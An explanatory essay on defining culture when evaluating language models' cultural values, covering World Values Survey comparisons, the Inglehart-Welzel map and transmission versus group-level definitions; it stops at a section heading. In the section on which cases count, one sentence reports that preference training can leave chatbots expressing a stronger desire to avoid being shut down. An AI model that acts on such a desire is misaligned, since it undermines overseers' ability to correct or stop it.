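# Defining culture when evaluating the cultural values of language models

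## What it means to evaluate a model's cultural values

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them for facts, but also about marriage, religion, work and politics, where the answers often favor one view over others. Researchers who evaluate a model's cultural values try to find out which views its answers favor. They usually ask the model questions from an international opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries.

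For example, respondents to the World Values Survey rate the statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) lists four possible answers, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Responses differ a good deal between countries. IHSN's online catalogue of survey data gives the counts for the United States (*World Values Survey*, 2024) and Iraq (*World Values Survey*, 2023).

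| Answer | United States, 2017 | Iraq, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 3.1% | 33.6% |
| Agree | 16.4% | 30.1% |
| Disagree | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| Strongly disagree | 24.4% | 10.7% |

These are raw counts, so they describe the people whom the survey reached and only roughly the population. A few respondents gave no answer.

Suppose that a model picks "disagree". Most of the Americans also picked it, but only a quarter of the Iraqis did. Whether this shows that the model has American values depends on how the researcher asked the question, what she counts as a match and, less obviously, how she defines culture.

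### Where a model's answer can come from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can affect how it answers a question about working mothers. They first train it on a vast body of human writing, which includes many people's views on mothers and jobs. They then fine-tune it, which means giving it example conversations to imitate. After that, they usually train it on preferences, which are judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. The user's instructions, known as the prompt, can then shift the answer without changing the model.

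Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied the later stages of training in small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as support, neutral or oppose. Fine-tuning had the largest effect. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of support rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its replies came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to give neutral, refusal-like answers. Preference training usually changed little, because the better and worse answers in the standard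 data sets expressed similar views. The experiment left out the first stage of training, so it compares only the effects of the later stages.

### Values, alignment and proxies

Social scientists have no agreed definition of a value. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study that put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages, the usual definitions share the idea that values concern what people find important, or right and wrong, and guide how people act. This is difficult to apply to a model because it is unclear whether anything is important to it. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating a model's value as the position behind its replies. They compute it as the average probability of support, neutrality and opposition over many questions on one topic. By that standard, a single "disagree" about working mothers is a stance and only weak evidence of a value.

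Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's outputs match the values, beliefs and norms of a named group. Measuring it requires an operationalisation, a concrete procedure that stands for the abstract concept, and a proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture. The usual proxy is country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses country but calls it "a gross simplification". *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines cultures by language and region instead, so Iraq and Jordan together represent Arab culture. An Iraqi respondent's answer about working mothers therefore counts towards Arab culture in that study, but would count towards Iraqi culture in a country-by-country study.

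### The survey and the map

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. In each one, interviewers ask a representative national sample a standard set of questions on subjects including democracy, religion, family and work. The survey is run in waves. Wave 7, which has 294 questions, ran from 2017 to 2022 and had its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Wave 8 started in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page lists its planned span as 2024 to 2026. Researchers who study language models favor the WVS because its results are public, numerical and available by country. The survey does not capture everything people mean by culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that self-reported answers may not reflect social norms and historical context.

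The Inglehart-Welzel map uses part of the survey to plot each country as a single point. Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, and Christian Welzel proposed that two dimensions account for most of the variation between societies. According to *WVS Cultural Map* (World Values Survey, 2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to kin in planning their lives. A country's position depends on ten indicators. *Inglehart's values* lists them, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people and whether homosexuality can be justified. The item on working mothers is not among them, so a model's answer to it does not affect the model's position on the map.

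Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's models on the map using the same calculation as for countries. They standardised the human answers to the ten indicators and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of questions along which respondents differ most. Two components, which together explained 39% of the variation, became the axes. Applying the same weights to a model's ten answers gives its point on the map, and they measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance from that point to a country's point. A short distance means close alignment, but the model and the country may still differ greatly on anything the ten indicators leave out.

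### Default, simulated and reported answers

A researcher can ask a model about working mothers in different ways. She can ask the question without naming a country or persona and record the model's default answer. She can tell the model to reply as an Iraqi and record a simulated answer. Or she can ask what percentage of Iraqis would choose each option and record the distribution the model reports. These are different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, but studies often treat them all as the model's cultural values.

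A model's default answers are hard to obtain because, as *LLMs and Cultural Values* found, models with no assigned perspective reply sometimes as a human and sometimes as a machine. When asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the latter case that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure. Models also gave usable replies less often when the prompt gave no perspective (89.7%) than when it asked in English for the view of a person from a particular country (96.6%). The study dropped the no-perspective answers from its main analysis. Tao and colleagues had avoided the problem by opening each prompt with "You are an average human being" or one of nine variants. They call the result the model's default response, though the prompt already assigns a minimal persona.

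To get simulated answers, Tao and colleagues changed the prompt's opening to describe an average human being born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's default answers lay 0.20 from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as a Jordanian, its distance from Jordan shrank to 0.36, but when it was prompted to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland grew to 2.43. So a model whose default answers are very close to Finland's can be poor at simulating a Finn.

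What a good simulation demonstrates is also debatable. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) objects that prompts naming a nationality conflate knowledge of a culture with the values a model represents. The objection seems right, since an American sociologist could fill in the questionnaire much as a typical Iraqi would without sharing Iraqi views on working mothers.

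When a model reports a distribution of answers, it is estimating a fact about other people, so the task explicitly involves knowledge. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method directly with simulation, using 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans and three pairs of models. Each pair included a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, and its post-trained version, the kind that people chat with. In one task, the model answered as individual respondents and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it stated the percentages directly. The researchers scored both by Wasserstein distance, which penalises an estimate more the further it places people from their correct positions on the answer scale.

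The post-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average error of 0.347 when it estimated percentages and 0.643 when it simulated respondents. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.582, so the model did better than this baseline at estimation but worse at simulation. Its base version had errors of 0.460 at estimation and 0.443 at simulation. Across all three pairs of models, the base version was better at simulation, while the post-trained version was usually better at estimation. Grief-Albert and colleagues consider one possible explanation, which is that post-training narrows a model to a single assistant character that then simulates every respondent.

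*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already described the same split as a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", in which models stated a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency on nine tasks from behavioural science, except that models built specifically to predict human behaviour tended to do better at simulation. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones. Some designs combine the two methods. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, asks each simulated persona for a set of percentages (say, 30% for A and 70% for B) and then averages them over the personas.

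There is a simpler reason to keep default answers apart from distributions, and the table above is enough to show it. A common measure of the gap between two sets of answers, $P$ and $Q$, is total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\lvert P(o)-Q(o)\rvert$$

Here $o$ runs over the answer options, and the result lies between 0 (identical shares) and 1 (no overlap). Excluding people who gave no answer, a model that always picks "disagree", the most popular American answer, is 0.44 from the American sample and 0.75 from the Iraqi one. The American and Iraqi samples are also 0.44 apart, so the model is no closer to the Americans than the Iraqis are. This is because Americans disagree among themselves, while the model always gives the same answer.

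### Two meanings of culture

The transmission definition describes culture as information that can affect behaviour and was acquired from others by social learning. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) traces this idea to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Group-level accounts describe culture as a property of a group. For example, the most commonly used definition in language technology, according to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), refers to the "artifacts and practices shared by a social group".

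A researcher using the transmission definition would ask where the model learned to disagree with the item on working mothers. Survey tables don't contain this information, so she would have to look at the training data, or change the data and see whether the answer changes, as Bhatia and colleagues did for immigration. Under this definition, an answer learned from other people's writing can count as culture even if no country's population gives it. Work on cultural evolution takes a similar view of models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as reservoirs and conduits of cultural information, and *Technohybridism* (2026) takes up the idea of a "machine culture" in which machines generate, transmit and select cultural variants.

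An evaluator who defines culture at the group level asks which group's answers the model's answers resemble, and she needs a table of each group's survey answers to find out. This comparison does not explain how the model came to give its answers.

The two questions are separate because a model's answers can resemble a group's without having been learned from that group. A program that picks one of the four options at random has learned nothing from anybody, yet its answers would lie 0.14 from the Iraqi sample and 0.31 from the American one. A study that looked only for the nearer country would match it to Iraq. A defender of the group-level account can fairly reply that one item proves little and that a real resemblance has to hold across many questions. Testing more items would expose the random program, but it would not show where a model that passed the test had learned its answers.

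### What depends on the difference

The best-known claim in this research is that language models have a Western bias. Tao and colleagues found that the default answers of OpenAI's models most closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They suggest that English prompts, unbalanced training text or the values of American developers could be the cause, but cannot decide between them. Distance on a cultural map measures how similar the answers are, but does not show how the values were transmitted to the models.

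Companies that want to adapt a product to its users face a related problem. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained separate versions of a Llama model on World Values Survey (WVS) answers from ten cultures, then tested how well each version recognised offensive language in every culture. If the training had taught the versions distinct cultures, each should have done best on its own. Their score for this would be 1 if every version did so. It was 0.76, and the results showed no clear advantage for versions tested on their own culture. Survey answers were evidently not enough to teach the models what people in a given place find offensive.

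Some researchers want to use models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini answer the item on working mothers as simulated Dutch, British and German respondents. In all three countries the simulated answers were closer than the real ones to the socially desirable end, by 0.03, 0.09 and 0.14 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. Predicting individuals' answers is harder. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave three models the demographic profiles of 100 real WVS respondents. On questions about gender, the models gave the person's exact answer between 30% and 42% of the time, depending on the model and the method, which Yu and colleagues describe as slightly above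 random. A pollster who needs only the national totals may do better to ask a post-trained model for the percentages directly.

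## Culture as socially transmitted information

Someone who believes that children suffer when their mother has a paid job may have heard it from her parents, read it in a magazine or concluded it from raising her own children. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how ideas and skills spread through populations and change, would call the belief cultural if it came from her parents or the magazine, but not if she reached it through her own experience alone. This classification doesn't depend on how many of her compatriots agree with her.

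### The wording of the definition

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) defines culture as "information capable of affecting individuals' behavior" that people learn socially, for example by being taught or by imitating, from "other members of their species". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats this definition as typical of the field. Alex Mesoudi's 2011 book on cultural evolution defines culture more briefly as information "acquired from other individuals via social transmission mechanisms", such as imitation, teaching and language. *Does culture include artifacts* (2011), a post on the blog On Memetics, compares the two definitions and welcomes the removal of the species restriction, which it calls "dubious". *Machine Culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, applies the idea to artificial intelligence. Its definition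 keeps Richerson and Boyd's opening words, but the information comes "from other individuals via social transmission".

| | Richerson and Boyd | Mesoudi | Brinkmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What culture is | Information | Information | Information |
| Must it be able to affect behaviour? | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Whom it comes from | Members of the same species | Other individuals | Other individuals |
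| How it passes | Teaching, imitation, other social transmission | Social transmission, such as imitation, teaching or language | Social transmission |

The clause about behaviour makes little difference to an evaluator. It means that a sentence in the training data does not count as culture if it could never affect a model's answers, but she would not detect such a sentence anyway.

The species clause matters much more. Under Richerson and Boyd's wording, a parrot that learns a greeting from its owner has no culture, because the two belong to different species. For the same reason, nothing a language model learns from people can be culture, and neither can anything people learn from it. Replacing "members of their species" with "individuals" allows both to count. Brinkmann and colleagues need this change because they study culture that machines mediate or generate, but they credit the definition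 to Richerson and Boyd without mentioning the change. The field has not settled on the newer wording. Mesoudi's *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (2017) returns to Richerson and Boyd's sentence, including the species clause, while warning that its terms "hide huge complexity and caveats".

The newer wording still requires a model to count as an individual. Brinkmann and colleagues' glossary does not define "individual", and it is not obvious how the word applies to a program that holds thousands of conversations at once. Training on text also has to count as social transmission, although the model never meets the writers. The glossary supports this, since it defines social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual "or their products", and a text is a product. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly includes books and the internet among the sources from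 which people acquire cultural information.

### Social learning, traditions and cumulative culture

In 1952 the anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn counted 164 definitions of culture. Heyes (2020), in *Culture*, reduces the usage of evolutionary researchers to three senses, each narrower than the one before:

- **Social learning.** Culture is any information or behaviour that an animal acquires through social learning. Female grouse have it because they prefer males whom they have seen other females choose. Snails have it because they sometimes find prey by following other snails' slime trails.
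- **Tradition.** The behaviour must also be typical of a group and rare or absent in other groups of the species, and social learning must be the reason for the difference.
- **Cumulative culture.** The behaviour must also improve over successive rounds of social learning.

A difference in behaviour between groups is a tradition only if the members of a group learned the behaviour from one another. On the banks of the Po, in Italy, some groups of rats dive for molluscs and eat them, while others in the same area do not. Bennett Galef's research suggests that the diving groups live where there is little else to eat, so hunger may explain the difference without any rat having learned from another. Heyes concludes that mollusc-eating is probably not a tradition.

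Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro's experiment with homing pigeons shows how researchers can test for cumulative culture. Sasaki and Biro released one pigeon from the same site 12 times, then flew it another 12 times with an inexperienced partner. They then replaced the first bird with another novice, and continued until the fifth generation. The routes kept getting more efficient, while pigeons that made the same 60 flights alone, or always with the same partner, soon stopped improving. These comparison groups rule out practice as the explanation.

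All three wordings in the table define culture in Heyes's broadest sense, which she says has very little to do with what most people mean by the word. People who talk about a model's "American values" mean something closer to a tradition, though survey tables can show only that an answer is typical of Americans.

### Minds, knots and model weights

If culture is information, it should not matter what carries it. A recipe can be stored in a cook's memory, on a card or in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A definition of culture is medium-independent if the same information counts as culture in all of these places. The transmission definition must be medium-independent to apply to models, but its best-known version is only partly so.

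Richerson and Boyd use "information" to mean "any kind of mental state, conscious or not", that social learning produces or modifies. Taken strictly, this excludes a recipe card, and also a model's weights unless models have mental states. Later in the book they describe culture as "(mostly) information in brains" and accept that artefacts store some of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remark about mental states describes where most cultural information is found and was never meant as a definition. That reading allows a recipe card to hold cultural information, but it leaves "information" undefined. Boyd and Richerson had defined it in 1985 as something that lets low-energy causes have high-energy effects. The encyclopedia points out that science often does the reverse, using years of training and expensive equipment to produce a few pages of results.

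*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* has the same tension. It argues that evolution does not depend on any particular physical material, and accepts that behaviour, artefacts and written instructions can carry cultural information, but it also states that the substrate of culture is the brain.

Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, object to locating culture mainly in people's heads. They take up Richerson and Boyd's own example of the bowline, a knot that forms a fixed loop. People who tie it the same way may have different mental pictures of it, in which case the knot is what stays the same from person to person. A learner watches someone tie a bowline, forms an idea of how to do it and then ties one for others to see. One can describe this equally well as ideas producing ideas by way of knots or as knots producing knots by way of people. Sperber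 and Claidière see no reason to favor the first description, so they count behaviour and artefacts as cultural along with ideas.

On this view, both the text a model learns from and the text it writes can be cultural. But Sperber and Claidière also insist on "no mind, no culture", meaning that culture requires a population capable of mental representations. A group of models that exchanged messages without human influence would have culture on Brinkmann and colleagues' wording if the models counted as individuals. For Sperber and Claidière, the models would also need minds. This disagreement has little effect on how to evaluate today's language models, because people wrote much of the text these models learn from.

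On Memetics criticizes definitions of culture based on information for including information, such as a recipe, but leaving out what people make with it, such as a cake. This is less of a problem with language models, because their products are text, which carries information just as a recipe does.

The medium still affects what happens to the information it carries. Sperber and Claidière give the example of a picture of Madonna's face, which has a different cultural impact on a screen, in a stored file and on a CD cover. Similarly, a book gives every reader the same sentences, while a chatbot rewords its answer for each user and can respond to objections. Brinkmann and colleagues compare machines to books because they store culture, and to teachers because they can discuss it. Under a medium-independent definition, the information in a model can count as culture, but the definition doesn't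 establish how faithfully the model passes it on.

### Whether the category is too mixed to study

When the website Edge asked scientists in 2014 which idea was ready for retirement, John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, nominated culture and learning. In *Learning And Culture*, Tooby (2014) argues that when we call something cultural, we say only that information in one person's brain caused similar information in another's, without explaining how. He thinks the mechanisms have so little in common that a science of culture makes no more sense than a science of white things, such as eggshells, clouds and early MacBooks. People acquire a fear of snakes, a grammar and a taste in food through different mental programs, and he thinks scientists should study those programs instead.

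The anthropologist Pascal Boyer gave the same answer. In *Culture*, Boyer (2014) adds that to call a behaviour cultural is to state the statistical fact that it resembles what other people do, and that "a similarity does not cause anything".

Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, replied on the blog Cognition and Culture. He agrees that culture is not an explanation. He is an atheist who had an Italian Catholic education, and profanities still bother him although he no longer prays or goes to church. Attributing this to "his culture" doesn't explain why that part of his upbringing lasted and the others didn't. But he thinks why it lasted is a good question, and that the idea of socially transmitted information helps to ask it. He concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because people rebuild what they hear using what they already know. He answers the white-things comparison by arguing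 that a field can be defined by its questions and doesn't need a special class of objects. Physics and chemistry, for example, study things of every colour, and nobody proposes to abandon them for that reason.

In the comments, Olivier Morin defended even the study of white things, since they reflect light in a similar way and physicists made the surprising discovery that this light is a mixture of colours. Boyer answered that fuzziness had never been his complaint. "Bald men" is a fuzzy category too, but scientists can study the physiology of balding. He doubts that socially transmitted things have much in common beyond having been transmitted, though he accepts that this is largely an empirical question.

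Acerbi's reply justifies keeping "culture" as the name of a subject, but it does not answer Boyer's doubt, which also applies to language models. A model can get a value from web text, from example conversations or from raters, and these routes work differently. A researcher who calls a value "cultural" should also name the route, because knowing it would help anyone trying to change the value.

Dan Sperber, also in the comments, proposed treating culture as a matter of degree. An item is more cultural the more of its content comes from earlier items in a chain of transmission. On this view, even a dream is somewhat cultural, because it draws on stories and conversations. Another commenter, Andrew Buskell, asked how a mixture of two fully cultural items could be less than fully cultural. Tadeg Quillien replied that if someone combines the strings AAAAA and BBBBB into ABABB, the letters are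 inherited but their order is new.

Much of a language model's output is probably like ABABB. A paragraph about working mothers may take all its ideas from human writers but combine them in a way that none of them did. Under Sperber's proposal, the paragraph would be largely cultural, even though nobody could identify a single text as its source.

### Which cases count

The table applies the oldest and newest wordings to several cases. It assumes that a model can count as an individual.

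| Case | Richerson and Boyd | Brinkmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model absorbs a norm from web text | No | Yes |
| A model learns a preference from human raters | No | Yes |
| A model follows a line in its system prompt | No | Yes, but briefly |
| A model picks up a trait from another model | Unclear | Yes |
| A program finds a Go strategy by playing itself | No | No |
| A person copies the strategy from the program | No | Yes |
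| A person copies the strategy from another person | Yes | Yes |

A norm that a model learns from web text is the simplest case of socially transmitted information. Other individuals wrote the text, and the norm can affect the model's answers.

When human raters train a model, whether its behaviour counts as socially transmitted depends on what the raters passed on. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student that produces many attempts and the raters to teachers who pick the best. If the raters prefer polite refusals and the model learns to refuse politely, the preference came from them and counts. But this training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, such as chatbots expressing a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. The raters' choices may have caused that behaviour without any rater holding such a view. The learning was social, but it is hard to argue that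 the model acquired the desire from the raters. Sperber's proposal fits this case better than a yes-or-no answer, since the behaviour owes something to other people and a good deal to how the model generalised.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and one line might tell the model to treat elders with deference. That information comes from another individual, passes through language and changes what the model does. It therefore counts as culture under the wording of Richerson and Boyd's definition, even though training has not changed the model and the effect ends with the conversation. Sperber and Claidière noticed the same problem in human cases. When Helen warns John that the coffee is hot, he acquires information from a member of his species that affects his behaviour, yet nobody would call it culture. Richerson and Boyd clearly had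 widely shared beliefs, norms and skills in mind, but their definition sets no requirement for how far information spreads or how long it lasts. An evaluator can accept that the line about elders is cultural information without treating the resulting deference as something the model learned in training. The same caution applies to a prompt that tells a model to answer as an Iraqi.

The Llama model that became more neutral about immigration after training on GPT-3.5's replies apparently picked up a trait from another model, which counts as culture under Brinkmann and colleagues' wording. Applying Richerson and Boyd's definition would require deciding whether two models are members of one species, which the definition was not designed for. Copying a file of weights to a second computer gives the copy all the original's traits without any learning. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural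 evolution* contrasts social learning with genetic transmission, and copying a file looks more like the latter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether artificial intelligence amounts to a third form of evolution, alongside the genetic and the cultural.

The Go case shows most clearly that whether information is cultural depends on how it was acquired rather than on its content. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. It estimated that a human would play its 37th move in the second game once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo first learned from human games, so its play was partly cultural, and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people already knew and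 found better ones.

The strategies that AlphaGo Zero found were not culture, even when people already knew them, because the program worked them out by trial and error. The same opening was culture for a professional Go player who had learned it from a teacher. The program's new moves, though unchanged, became culture when people began to copy them.

According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professional Go players' decisions, as judged by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players improved partly by copying AlphaGo, but they also began to make moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's. Looking only for moves that match AlphaGo's would therefore miss some of its influence on human Go.

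This verdict on self-play depends on what counts as social learning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, counts learning as social whenever others influence it. On a broad reading of this definition, even AlphaGo Zero learned socially, because people invented Go and engineers built the program and gave it the rules. It then becomes hard to find any learning that isn't social. The definition can separate discovery from transmission only if social learning means getting the particular trait from someone else. Brinkmann and colleagues evidently read it this way, since they use AlphaGo Zero as an example of individual learning by machines.

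### What a measurement has to show

An evaluator who uses this definition and calls a model's value cultural is claiming that the model got the value from other individuals. She needs evidence for this beyond a resemblance between the model's answers and a country's, since even a program that answers at random can produce that resemblance.

Anthropologists have dealt with a similar problem since 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies are not independent of one another. For example, many societies that keep cattle also trace descent through the father. Keeping cattle might lead societies to trace descent this way, or they might have inherited both customs from a common ancestor. Mesoudi describes how researchers borrowed methods from biology to account for shared ancestry. Using these methods, they found that keeping cattle probably did lead societies to trace descent through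 the father.

Language models also share sources. If eight models all disagree that children suffer when a mother works, and all eight were trained on much the same web pages, the result is closer to one observation than to eight. Similarly, a model and a country may give the same answer because both got it from a third source, such as an international news agency, without either having influenced the other.

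Some studies of people provide better evidence because they separate social learning from other causes of behaviour. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, points to the descendants of immigrants, who become indistinguishable from long-term residents within one or two generations. Their genes come from one population and their surroundings from another, so the comparison separates two causes that usually go together. He also cites Albert Bandura's experiments of the 1960s, in which children who watched an adult attack a large inflatable doll later behaved more aggressively towards it than children who had watched a calm adult or seen no aggression. Bandura controlled what the children saw, so he could attribute the difference to it.

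Both designs are easier to apply to models than to people. A researcher can train copies of one model on different texts, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and compare their answers. These experiments are still much rarer than survey comparisons, partly because they cost more. They also require access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Even the developer may be unable to trace one answer to its sources in training data of hundreds of billions of words. Many evaluators therefore cannot gather the evidence that this definition requires.

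The transmission definition is also so broad that a language model trivially has culture, since nearly everything it can do, including spelling and arithmetic, comes from text that other individuals wrote. Sperber made the corresponding point about people in the Cognition and Culture discussion, remarking that the set of everything at least slightly cultural "doesn't correspond to anyone's idea of culture". An evaluator interested in values needs another criterion to identify them, because the definition does not distinguish a moral norm from the spelling of "necessary".

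If culture is socially transmitted information, an evaluator doesn't have to divide humanity into cultures before she starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes culture on this account as something that individuals have. Researchers who speak of a group's culture are usually summarising what its members have learned, and they identify the group by other means, such as ethnicity. An evaluator could therefore trace a model's reluctance to discuss religion to one batch of example conversations, and find a way to change it, without deciding which nation or civilisation the reluctance belongs to.

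A researcher needs to decide who belongs to a culture only if she wants to make a claim about a group. Brinkmann and colleagues want methods for checking which beliefs and values a model has learned, and they also want to know how far it "aligns with a target culture". Training experiments could show what a model has learned, but measuring alignment requires first deciding who belongs to the target culture and whose beliefs represent it.

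## Culture as a property of groups

People who call a belief "Iraqi" or "American" usually mean that it belongs to a group, and they may not know how anybody came to hold it. Group-level accounts define culture in this everyday sense. Older definitions included both the group and learning. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined culture as a "complex whole" of knowledge, art, law, custom and much else "acquired by man as a member of society". Kroeber and Kluckhohn also included both when they summarised the 164 definitions they had collected. They described culture as patterns of behaviour that people acquire and transmit through symbols, and called these patterns the distinctive achievement of human groups.

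Later summaries often omit that culture is learned. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases Tylor's list as capabilities and habits "expressed by members of a society". But a program that answers at random can express an opinion about working mothers that it didn't learn from anyone. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) lists what most of the 164 definitions have in common, and learning is not included. In most of them, culture is fairly stable, exists at several levels and consists of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that a population shares.

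Researchers who define culture by the group still disagree about what the group must have in common. It could be a distinctive way of life, an average score, a pattern of agreement or a set of meanings, and an evaluator would have to measure something different for each.

### A way of life that sets a group apart

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* that a common definition of culture in language technology is the way of life of a group of people, which distinguishes them from other groups. This is close to what Heyes calls a tradition, except that social learning need not explain the difference between groups. The mollusc-eating rats of the Po would qualify as having a culture even if they dive only because they are hungry.

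Evaluating culture as a "way of life" requires testing more than opinions. An evaluator might check how a model greets an elder, what it suggests serving at a wedding or who it assumes lives in a household. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, adopt this definition and list what it covers, including names, food, clothing, places of worship, beliefs and customs. But they test only how closely a Llama 3 model's answers to World Values Survey questions match the most popular answer in each of 18 countries. The survey's 13 topics include corruption and migration but not food or clothing. Further training on the model's own culture-specific answers raised its average score from 66.2 to 68.0 out of 100. This small gain is in matching majority opinion and does not measure how well the model knows the rest of a group's way of life.

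The other half of the definition is that culture distinguishes a group from others, so anything that all groups share is not part of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues built this idea into their scoring. They matched 303 Egyptian survey respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, then had models answer as each person. For each pair, they left out the questions that both people had answered the same way. This makes the score more sensitive to differences between the countries, but a model could be wrong about everything on which the pairs agree without lowering its score.

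### Average value scores

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede also made difference part of his definition. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* gives it as the "collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group or category of people from others. The category can be a nation or an organisation. In practice, Hofstede measured national culture by averaging the answers of IBM employees in each country. His 1980 book scored countries on four dimensions:

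- **Power distance:** how far the less powerful accept inequality of power as normal.
- **Individualism:** how far people prefer to act as individuals rather than as members of groups.
- **Masculinity:** how far assertiveness and success prevail over care and quality of life.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how nervous people become in unclear or unpredictable situations.

Most empirical research on culture in management has since used this framework, but it is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Even Minkov, who wrote with Hofstede for years, writes in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that the framework "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has fully replicated it.

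The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes people with ten types of values, such as security, tradition and power. A questionnaire describes someone, for example a person who wants to be rich, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. For countries, Schwartz uses a separate set of seven orientations, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, because values that go together in individuals may not go together in nations. He treats a country's averages as evidence of its culture, by which he means the ideals that its institutions encourage. Inglehart and Welzel's map also places countries by their averages, but on only two axes.

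On this account, an evaluator computes a score for the model and reports how far it is from each country's score. For the item on working mothers, the American average is 3.02 on the four-point scale and the Iraqi average is 2.13. A model that always chose "agree" (2) would be very close to the Iraqi average. Under the majority rule that Xu and colleagues use, the same model would be marked wrong, because the most popular Iraqi answer was "strongly agree", even though only about a third of Iraqis chose it.

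### Agreement among members

Another possibility is that a group has a culture on some question only to the extent that its members agree. Taras and colleagues argue that values must be shared to form a culture, and that a researcher who finds no sharing is probably studying personality. By this standard, Americans come closer than Iraqis to having a cultural position on working mothers, because more than half of the Americans chose the same option, while no more than 34% of the Iraqis chose any one option. An evaluator would need to measure the spread of a group's answers as well as their average, and she shouldn't mark a model down for missing the average on a question that divides the country.

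Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked for agreement about values in three data sets. These covered 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere agreed that values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important. Because these values are shared but don't distinguish one country from another, they count as culture on the agreement account but not on the way-of-life account. Only conformity values seemed to be good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

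A definition of culture based on agreement doesn't have to start from countries. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) uses only people's answers to the World Values Survey, not their ethnicity, gender or any other identity, to divide a society into groups with similar answers. Groups chosen this way are bound to be fairly uniform, but their members may not think of themselves as a group.

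### Meanings seen from inside

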